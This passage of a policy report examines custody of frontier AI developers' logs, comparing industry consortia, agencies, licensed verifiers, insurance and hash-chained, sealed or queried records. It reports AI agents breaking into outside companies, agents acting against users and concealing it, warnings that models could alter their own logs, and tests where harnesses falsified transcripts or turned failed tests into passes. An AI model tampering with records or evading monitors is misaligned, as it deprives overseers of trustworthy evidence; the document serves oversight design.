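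李 reports that the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Members have not decided who must take part. The planners do not expect Meta and many developers of open models to be assessed in the first round, and some people in the industry fear that the Authority will become a barrier to those competitors. If the Authority ever ran a shared log without those developers, their models would also be an obvious alternative for malicious users.

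### A voluntary club or a statutory consortium

The planned Authority is modeled on FINRA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Without that oversight, the Authority only partly resembles FINRA. FINRA answers to the SEC, and a brokerage firm that dislikes its rules cannot resign from FINRA and keep dealing with the public.

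| | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six companies, voluntarily | Still undecided | Every exchange and FINRA, by law |
| What it handles | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Standards for testing, incidents and auditors | Stock and options orders |
| Government supervisor | None | None planned | The SEC |

A consortium is quicker to set up than a statutory scheme, and its members can change its rules without waiting for a legislature. But the developer with the most to hide can refuse to join, submit less information than the others, or leave after an incident. A statute can make membership compulsory, set penalties for false or missing entries, and give a regulator the right to read the records and approve their format.

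The SEC wanted a complete view of the market and could have asked Congress for money to build its own system. It made the exchanges and FINRA build the CAT instead, largely because of how US law already divided the work. The exchanges and FINRA police their own members, so their staff would need the data for their own investigations. The SEC already supervised them, and the Securities Exchange Act lets it require them to act jointly. A settlement with the SEC in 2000 had also required a group of options exchanges to design a similar audit trail covering all of them.

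Congress would have to create most of this for AI. It would need to say which developers must join, what they must submit and which regulator supervises them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would each establish a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models. Such a regulator could let a consortium run the log under its supervision while keeping the right to inspect it, much as the SEC has done.

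### The antitrust objection

Competitors who pool information about their customers risk breaking antitrust law. From usage records, each developer could learn which of its rivals' products were growing, what customers used them for and how much they bought. Consortium members could use this information to coordinate prices or copy successful features. They could also set entry terms that a smaller competitor could not afford.

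Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google already face a September lawsuit accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have also sought an antitrust exemption that would let them agree on limits to development. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned their sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

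Those criticisms concern agreements about how fast to build and release models. A shared log need not restrict what any developer sells, so it should be easier to defend. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Forum's agreement supports this view, because its members have exchanged threat information under antitrust safeguards since 2025.

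Others reply that companies will hold back while the boundary is unclear. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, want legislation to keep that uncertainty from deterring legitimate security work. The uncertainty has grown because the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, has asked the agencies to cover AI safety in any new version. In the meantime, a consortium could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which is a formal opinion on proposed conduct. ProMarket suggests using these letters as a safeguard against cartels.

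Congress is considering a narrower form of protection. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) summarises a bill that would give developers a defence in antitrust cases when they collaborate in good faith exclusively on a covered AI security risk. Current law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but not about comparable threats to AI. As PolicyRisk's *S5105* explains, the companies would have to prove their good faith, and the bill would still forbid them to fix prices or divide up markets. The defence would fit a joint search for one attacker fairly well, but it would be harder to apply to a permanent store of usage records, because most of those records have nothing to do with an attack.

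Good log design can remove much of the remaining danger. Only the operator's staff should be able to search records across companies, and a developer should receive nothing about a rival's customers beyond a warning about a specific suspect. Avin and colleagues add that common standards raise fewer antitrust concerns when governments mandate them, or when companies develop them openly and let everyone use them on fair terms. A statutory consortium could meet both conditions, and its regulator could ban commercial use of the records. But creating one would require an act of Congress, and the developers are planning a voluntary body because their attempt to secure federal oversight stalled.

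## The case for an independent body

A consortium would still leave AI developers in control of the evidence about themselves. Other industries rarely allow this where a hidden failure could kill people or ruin investors. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that drug companies don't decide whether their own trials justify approval, and listed companies don't sign off their own accounts. Both writers have a stake in the answer, since Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private verifiers for AI, and Hadfield helped to develop the idea.

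The events of summer 2026 partly support the case for an independent body. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered either company's incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Their claim fits the Anthropic cases but is too strong for the Hugging Face attack, which the victim detected and reported to the FBI. In August, while assembling files to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed.

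These records sat unread, though nobody appears to have hidden them. An outside custodian that stored the same transcripts without searching them would also have missed the intrusions. But the fourth incident was discovered because Anthropic was preparing files for an outside reader, which suggests that regular outside readers would find more.

Outsiders also can't check a developer's claims against records they aren't allowed to see. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to write working malware in testing. The transcripts would show how many attempts the testers made, which tools the model had, and whether the company left out a test that went badly, but the published result may not. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that publishing everything would not solve this, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Someone independent therefore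 has to read the transcripts on the public's behalf.

A newer argument is that an AI agent that can reach a developer's logs might alter them, even if every employee is honest. A copy on computers the agent cannot reach would survive. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and that developers should protect the tools for observing them as critical security infrastructure. Earlier that year, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. A similar exercise at OpenAI followed, and both turned up new vulnerabilities.

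### A public agency

A legislature could give the job to an agency with government-appointed leaders and a budget funded by taxes or by fees on developers. An agency is the natural one of the possible independent bodies to give the power to compel evidence.

One model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports a proposal by two legal researchers, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, for a similar federal body for serious AI incidents. It could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. It would open an investigation only on clear triggers and examine only the incident, and the law would protect some confidential material. The body would hold no records until an incident occurred, and developers would presumably have to preserve them,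 as aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for the Board.

Support for such powers grew because OpenAI set the terms on which outsiders could investigate the Hugging Face attack. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026).

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes an agency that would examine developers routinely as well as after accidents. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would test their models and inspect their safety practices from the start, much as the Federal Reserve assigns standing teams to the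 largest banks. Accredited private verifiers could later take over some checks of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but the government would always decide whether that framework was good enough.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues for starting with public examiners because there are only about five frontier developers, and governments usually license private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. Public examiners could also start sooner, and the companies they examine would not be paying them. Khan accepts that the work could outgrow an agency as models and internal uses multiply. Staffing is the harder problem. A draft House bill implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, but the centre would have to compete with the developers' salaries, and most qualified recruits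 would come from the developers.

An agency that only inspects records also avoids most of the privacy and political risks of one that stores everybody's conversations.

### A non-profit custodian

A non-profit's board appoints its managers, and donors, grants or fees pay for its work. It could hold whatever developers agreed to give it, but it could not compel them to provide anything unless a statute or contract gave it that right. But it would not belong to any government, so regulators in several countries might accept it more readily than they would accept one another's agencies.

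None of the main proposals would put a non-profit permanently in charge of developers' logs. The nearest working example of such a role is METR's investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to extensive non-public information for a report published in May 2026. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes hiding what they had done.

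In July, METR proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need complete transcripts, or the environments the agents had worked in, to reconstruct what happened. They would track how an agent's reasoning changed during the incident and check whether several copies of a model had colluded. They would also interview staff, run the models in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. To investigate further, they could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

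The model and its training data therefore have to be preserved along with the log. If the developer has deleted either, researchers can establish what an agent did but may never learn why. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower one to supply basic facts sooner. It proposes giving researchers access while leaving custody with the developer.

A non-profit also needs money that doesn't come with obligations. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits, had raised $7.5 million by January towards the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Fortune (2026). Its funders include Fathom and an AI insurance company, both of which could benefit from demand for audits. It also accepts donations from employees of frontier developers, but not executives.

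An independent body would also have to pay for security. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that stored transcripts from several developers would attract more determined attackers.

### Government-licensed verifiers

A government could instead license private firms or non-profits to inspect developers. Advocates call them independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The state decides what safety outcomes it wants, and the IVOs compete to check whether developers achieve them. Advocates argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their methods faster.

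AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports mixed progress in the states. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia is studying the model. A California bill offering developers protection from lawsuits failed.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's two upper tiers of developers, both measured over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

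Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer would also have to retain an IVO, which would judge whether the framework is adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs, but each developer would choose one and pay it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives both the annual auditor and the IVO a right to the records they reasonably need. The developer can impose stricter conditions on the auditor, including bans on taking notes, copying files or removing them from the premises. Its security rules for an IVO must be narrowly tailored to protect confidential business information. A developer that denies an IVO access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, which the Attorney General would seek in court. The IVO could not issue a subpoena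 itself.

An IVO would report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer would have no chance to soften it first. Both the developer and the IVO would have to keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years, and the Under Secretary could demand them. If an IVO relied on a transcript, a copy could therefore survive outside the developer's custody.

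The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties in this area. Its sponsors aimed that clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the annual audits that Illinois plans to start in 2028 might never begin.

### Registries and regular filings

An independent body would have less to do running a registry than conducting audits, because developers send a registry a fixed list of facts. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to register with the Under Secretary every year and pay a fee. The register would record each developer's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not its models. Developers would publish facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, in a report on their own websites.

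A model registry could also hold developers' deployment records, with a small loss of privacy. An investigator could then check a developer's account of which version was running against an entry made at the time. Developers already keep this information, so moving it to a registry is probably the easiest transfer of custody to justify.

ARI would add quarterly filings on how far AI is automating a developer's own research, with measures such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a human examined. Developers would have four business days to report any material change in automation between filings. Because the filings would contain only summary figures, ARI would require developers to keep the underlying records and let the regulator, or a verifier acting for it, inspect them when a filing looked wrong.

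### Access at the four assurance levels

A right of access can mean anything from a guided tour to permanent monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Records and systems the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The model's answers and reasoning in the auditor's own tests; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Differences between policy and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
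| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; some training data | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; all models; internal safety communications; continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
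| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; model weights; facilities, at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When the paper appeared in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. It suggests that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

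The jump from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most for logging. An auditor who reads a random 1% of transcripts has a 1% chance of reading any particular run. If ten runs went badly wrong, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. Auditors with access to the whole archive can improve those odds by searching it with software, though such a search can also fail, as Anthropic's first one did.

Developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier should be able to afford even the most thorough audit. Each spends an average of more than $3 billion a year on AI development, and the audit would cost well under 1% of that.

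*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Auditors can't compel access under this scheme, so it works only if a bad audit has consequences for the developer, such as losing a government contract or its insurance.

### Which proposals would move the records

Nearly all these proposals give outsiders a right to look and leave the original records where they are.

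| Proposal | Who examines the developer | What the examiner could compel | Where the records would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Private auditors | Nothing without a supporting law or contract | With the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | An auditor the developer hires | Access, through the courts | With the developer, which may forbid copying |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Access, through the courts | With the developer; the IVO also keeps supporting materials |
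| ARI's framework | Government examiners, later joined by verifiers | Inspections, filings and the keeping of records | With the developer; the regulator holds the filings |
| METR's investigations | Independent researchers | Nothing without a supporting law or contract | With the developer |
| Arnold and Llerena's agency | Federal investigators | Documents and testimony | With the developer until an investigation opens |

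Access is enough if the records still exist and nobody has changed them, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't guarantee that. Its five-year rule protects materials that support an IVO's report, but a developer could delete a transcript before an IVO asks for it. A general duty to keep transcripts would reduce this risk, and tamper-evident storage of the kind AAL-4 requires would expose later changes. If the developer's copy were gone, however, the transcript could be read only from a copy held elsewhere.

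The argument for moving records to an independent body is strongest for transcripts of internal tests, which involve no customers and often have no corresponding record at another company. These transcripts can also reveal what an unreleased model can do, so that body would need security as good as the developer's. A second copy of ordinary usage records adds much more privacy risk, so a right of access with a firm retention rule seems better for those.

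### Auditors that developers choose and pay

An auditor can be legally separate from a developer and still depend on it for income. AI Frontiers considers this the key flaw in current plans for IVOs, since a verifier that reports serious problems may lose its client to a more forgiving competitor. The pressure is greater than in ordinary auditing because there are only about five frontier developers, so a verifier that offends one loses about a fifth of its market.

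The FRONTIER Act contains some safeguards. The annual auditor's fee could not depend on its findings, and the Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether IVOs remained independent of the industry. But the bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess, so a lenient IVO would seldom have to pay damages. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

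ARI would allow limited protection from lawsuits while government examiners check the same things as IVOs, and reduce it once the public depends mainly on IVOs. Developers would pay IVOs through a fund run by the regulator. The regulator would also cap how much of an IVO's revenue could come from one developer, though such a cap is hard to meet in a market with five customers. ARI's most useful idea is for the developer to choose one verifier and the government to assign another. A large difference between their findings would prompt a review, so a lenient verifier would have to worry about what the other one found.

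*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for funding at AAL-3 to come from someone other than the developer. It recommends a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US listed companies. Changing who pays and who chooses the auditors addresses the cause of the conflict of interest, whereas disclosure rules only warn readers that it exists.

### Mandatory insurance and its weaknesses

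AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money when a claim arrived, so it would have a reason to inspect the developer's logs before setting a premium and to charge more if the developer refused. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) sets out a version with three layers: compulsory private policies, an industry-run pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal backing for insurers against extreme losses.

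Insurers can't easily set those premiums today. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that they lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. Many are adding AI exclusions to their policies. CSIS recommends a federal incident database to supply the missing data, along with licensed IVOs. Freedman and Hadfield likewise argue that insurers need a trusted outside assessment before they can judge catastrophic risks. If so, insurance couldn't replace outside verifiers, because insurers would depend on their assessments.

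An insurer's incentive to monitor is also weakest for the largest disasters. CSIS and *Reinsuring AI* both propose that the government absorb losses too big for private insurers. That may be necessary, but an insurer that won't pay for a catastrophe has less reason to search the transcripts for signs of one. A developer could weaken the incentive further by buying cover from an insurer it owns, unless the law forbade it.

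An insurer also might not share what it found. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of an AI insurance company asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or just use legal manoeuvres to protect their clients from liability. An insurer facing a large claim would prefer to keep a damaging transcript out of court. A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore need a separate duty to preserve transcripts and disclose incidents to a regulator.

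## The case for dividing custody between several parties

Divided custody would leave the records with the developer, place their hashes with an outside keeper, and give a regulator the legal right to open particular records. The keeper could not leak conversations because it would never receive them, and officials would read the records relevant to an inquiry without copying data in bulk.

Since hashes can't stop a developer from destroying a record or never making it, the case for this arrangement depends on what accompanies them.

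### How a hash chain works

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a record of any length into a 64-character hash, and the same record always produces the same hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record, but an outsider could guess a short, predictable entry and hash the guess to check it. Adding a random string to each record before hashing prevents this.

Chaining the hashes protects a whole log:

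1. The developer's software hashes the first record.
2. It hashes each later record together with the hash before it, so every hash depends on all the earlier records.
3. At fixed times, it sends the latest hash and the number of records so far to the outside keeper, which notes when they arrived.
4. Later, an investigator obtains the records from the developer, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the keeper's copy.

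Suppose a test of an unreleased model produces four records, and the developer deposits the final hash, D16F, with the keeper. An employee then tries to hide what happened, either by changing record 2 to read "an internal server" or by deleting record 3. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original hash | After changing record 2 | After deleting record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
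| 1. Test starts | 7C1E | 7C1E | 7C1E |
| 2. Agent contacts an outside server | A904 | 3FD2 | A904 |
| 3. Agent switches off a safeguard | 52BB | E867 | (deleted) |
| 4. Test ends | D16F | 0B9A | 48C3 |

The change to record 2 alters its hash and every hash after it. The deletion leaves the first two hashes intact, but the software now combines record 4 with A904 instead of 52BB, and the count falls from four to three. With either alteration, or both, the final hash is no longer D16F. The investigator learns that someone altered the log, but not who.

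The outside keeper is essential because an employee who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash, leaving no visible break in the chain. Without an outside copy, even a forger who doesn't recompute the hashes can escape detection. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, planted edits and deletions at ten points in a log of 10,000 events. A bare chain exposed them at nine points but missed them at the last event, because no later hash depends on it. Committing to the events in batches closed that gap. Storing the batch hashes externally also exposed forks, in which an operator shows different versions of a log to different readers.

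Batching also lets an investigator check one record without seeing the others. The software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. With this structure, known as a Merkle tree, an investigator needs just seven other hashes to check one record in a batch of 100.

### Choosing the outside keeper

Bindschaedler and colleagues stored their hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. They estimate that storing hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Recording each event took about 48 millionths of a second.

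Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for tampering. If an agent produces one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds for an intruder or the agent itself to alter the newest entries before the developer lodges the hash externally. Batches of ten reduce that to ten seconds and raise the low-cost price to about $23. A developer that expects trouble could also delay lodging a hash. If hashes are due at fixed times, a late one is a warning sign, provided someone is watching for it.

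A blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on whom to trust. If a law named the keeper, a time-stamping service or a public register would probably be simpler. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this for parties that have agreed on an auditor. The keeper must be outside the developer's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if an append-only log is kept in the operator's own domain. The hashes are tiny and don't reveal the log's contents, so a developer could lodge copies of them in several countries, which would suit governments that don't trust a single custodian.

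### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes match, nobody has altered, removed or reordered the records since the developer submitted the hash. A match does not prove that the records were true or complete when the software wrote them.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit directly. It gave a coding agent's harness a hash chain over its own log, then made the harness falsify that log. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. It would also pass if an agent wrote a false account of its own work into a transcript.

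Records can also be incomplete without any deception. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and prompts the model to send only one. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection message. In one set of tests, calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs for this or a similar reason, and the records didn't show that anything was missing.

A hash also can't restore a transcript that a developer has destroyed, though the lodged hash and count can show that it existed. A law that relied on hashes would therefore need a penalty for missing records severe enough that a developer would never gain by destroying one.

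### Counting what should be there

Sequence numbers reveal some missing records. If a log jumps from record 211 to record 213, an investigator knows to ask about 212. Deleting records from the end of the log leaves no gap in the numbering, but lodging the total number of records with another party makes those deletions detectable. Neither measure reveals an event that the software never recorded, because the next event takes its number.

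An investigator needs a count from someone else to find such an omission. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a company says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway, which a different team runs, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The investigator needs another record to determine which explanation is correct.

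Zhao also proves more generally that if an agent could break a rule without changing any record outside its operator's control, no reliable test can confirm that it always obeyed the rule. This holds even if the operator's own log has signatures and hash chains. Proving a violation is easier. If the rule is that emails need approval and the approval log is complete, one authenticated email without an approval is enough.

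Dai and colleagues built and tested an independent record, in which a separate program logged every message between the harness and the model, each process the agent started, and each file it changed. On 84 runs, with matching rules fixed in advance, comparing this record with the account being checked exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms. Careful reading was less effective in a related test, where the best AI reader noticed about half the alterations and a majority of human readers noticed 37%.

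The program had to monitor the agent's actions as well as its messages. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model, so the messages and the harness's own record contained the same false result. The program's record of how the test process ended revealed the falsification in all 11 cases.

That outside ledger creates a privacy problem because it holds at least as much text as the records it is used to check. An outside body running one would collect the conversations that divided custody was supposed to leave with the developer. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed for the check. In the email example, these might be the sender, recipient, time and a hash of the attachment.

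When a bank or software company rents a model, the model's supplier can provide another check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's own copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside ledger exactly. But a frontier developer testing its own model is both operator and supplier, so an outside body would have to run the ledger on the developer's network or look for evidence in the computers themselves.

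### Sealed copies

A developer could also deposit an encrypted copy of each record with an outside custodian, to be opened only after an incident. The text would survive even if the developer deleted the original.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built much of the software needed to divide custody. It derives a key for each batch from a master key, and a key for each record from the batch key. An auditor investigating three records out of a thousand receives only those three keys and can't decrypt the others. After decrypting a record, the auditor hashes it and checks the result against the lodged hash.

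Their operator keeps the master key, however, so the design works only while the operator cooperates. For a sealed copy to be useful against an unwilling developer, someone else must hold the keys. A legislature could divide the master key between a regulator and a court so that neither could open anything alone. The key-holders would have to release keys for individual records, because anyone with a batch key can read the whole batch. A developer might also seal an empty file, so the regulator would need to open a few copies at random to check for this.

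The prototype leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because suppliers may forbid customers to log it. Incident investigators want that text, so a legal duty to deposit sealed transcripts would have to include it explicitly. The method best suits transcripts of internal tests, since they contain few private conversations. A custodian could destroy the keys to users' conversations when the retention period ended, though Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise that this would satisfy data protection law.

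### Queries on the developer's premises

An outsider can answer many questions without reading any transcripts. Suppose a regulator wants to know how often agents kept trying to reach the internet after a safeguard had blocked them. The regulator writes a query, and the developer runs it on its own machines and sends back only the total. If the number is alarming, the regulator can use its legal powers to read the transcripts behind it.

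Ojewale and colleagues describe a related method for checking links between different companies' records. Each company publishes signed references to its records, along with a few fields that are safe to disclose, such as the model version and a hash. An auditor can then confirm, for example, that a bank's log and its supplier's log refer to the same model without seeing the contents of either log.

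A developer could cheat by running the query on an incomplete log. Hashes lodged with the outside keeper make this harder, because the regulator can require the query to report how many records it read and recompute their hash chain, then compare both results with the keeper's. Events that the developer never logged would still be missing from the total.

Totals can also expose individuals. If a regulator asks for one total covering all hospitals and another covering all but one, subtraction gives the figure for the remaining hospital. The query system can withhold results for small groups or add small random errors to its answers. Ojewale and colleagues leave the second technique, differential privacy, for future work on sensitive logs.

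### Cloud providers as record keepers

Frontier developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which keep their own records for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes using these records for oversight. Providers would give regulators high-level usage figures on request and keep the details confidential unless an enforcement case or lawsuit required them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what providers already collect, including chip type, hours used, power drawn and network traffic. Ansari rates this form of monitoring as ready to deploy now, unlike most proposals for building monitoring into the chips.

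A compute provider's billing records offer an independent count to compare with a developer's logs of internal work. If the logs account for 900,000 chip-hours in a month and the provider billed for a million, a regulator can ask what the other 100,000 were for. This check could reveal an undeclared training run, but it is too coarse to detect a single missing agent transcript.

The following physical measurements can add some detail, although none shows what a model did. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports distinguishing training from other work with 97% accuracy by measuring a single chip's power draw, a method that doesn't need the operator's cooperation. When the researchers disguised training as ordinary use in four ways, an improved detector caught at least 99% of it for three of them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply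 Current* (2026) examines ways an operator might evade detection, including running training in the capacity that declared work leaves spare.

The main weakness of a cloud provider's records is that they are incomplete. Ansari notes that they don't cover a company's own data centres or its use of other providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that one actor could pose as many customers and split a job among them. Providers also aren't always independent of developers. Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, Amazon and Google have ties to Anthropic, and Google runs its own models on its own cloud. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore proposes applying the same duties to companies that supply their own computing.

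A 2023 US executive order required reports on large computing clusters and training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. A rule proposed in 2024 would make US cloud providers identify foreign customers and report certain large training runs (summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024), but the Department of Commerce appears not to have finalised it. In November 2026 the administration announced export rules on identifying the users of some overseas data centres, according to V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*. The proposed rule and the export rules are aimed mainly at foreign users, so they would do little to check a US developer working at home.

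### Comparing the four forms

| Form | What outsiders learn | Main cost | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lodged hashes | How many records exist and whether anyone has changed them | A few dollars per 100,000 events | Entries that were false or missing from the start |
| Sealed copies | Nothing at first; the full text of selected records after an incident | Storing a second copy and guarding the keys | The people who hold the keys |
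| On-site queries | Totals | Staff to write and vet queries, and a common log format | The developer's choice of which log to search |
| Cloud records | Who used how much computing power, and roughly what for | Low, because providers already collect them | Private data centres and providers with a stake in the developer |

Lodged hashes are cheap and private enough to require for every kind of record. Sealed copies make the most sense for internal test transcripts, and on-site queries for usage records. Cloud records are too coarse to replace any of these, but a regulator could use them to decide where to look.

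### Draft formats and working prototypes

Standards bodies are drafting two documents on AI logging, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European standard prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that both advanced in the spring, but neither was final when Zhao checked in September. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the international draft covers when a system should log, what it should record about errors, and who may read or delete the logs. The draft offers a sample data structure but does not require it, so two developers could both follow the standard and still produce logs that are hard to combine.

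*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more specific log format. Each record would have 11 compulsory fields, including the time, the agent, the action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. At the end of a session, the software would produce a hash of the whole session, which the developer would deposit elsewhere. But the model's name is optional, so a valid log might not identify the model that made a decision. The format also bans raw inputs and outputs, so a developer would have to preserve the text separately.

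When privacy law requires a deletion, Sharif's format replaces the record with a marker that keeps the record's original hash. The rest of the chain can still be checked, but a developer could use a false privacy request to remove an embarrassing record, so a regulator would need evidence that each request was genuine. The proposal is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and it was due to expire on September 29, 2026. A separate draft from one of the task force's working groups requires tamper-evident records. Zhao notes that the minimum fields in that draft include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

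Working software exists for several parts of the system. Ojewale and colleagues have released a small program that records technical events and human approvals in one hash chain, but doesn't encrypt them. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their software mostly on simulated activity, plus 38 events from real coding agents. Dai and colleagues tested theirs with real agents on 14 tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes.

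Products in use are further behind. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Hashing should scale easily to a frontier developer's traffic, but an independent ledger would take more upkeep, because each log format needs its own matching rules and developers keep changing their harnesses.

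## Whether developers keep, read and hand over their own records

Frontier developers hold nearly all the records of what their models do, so the incidents of 2026 show how well that arrangement works. A developer can fail to keep a record, keep it without reading it, or read it without showing it to anyone else.

### What the developers had kept

Keeping records was the smallest of the problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs that found incidents dating back to April. The company had kept the transcripts even though no EU logging duty was yet in force.

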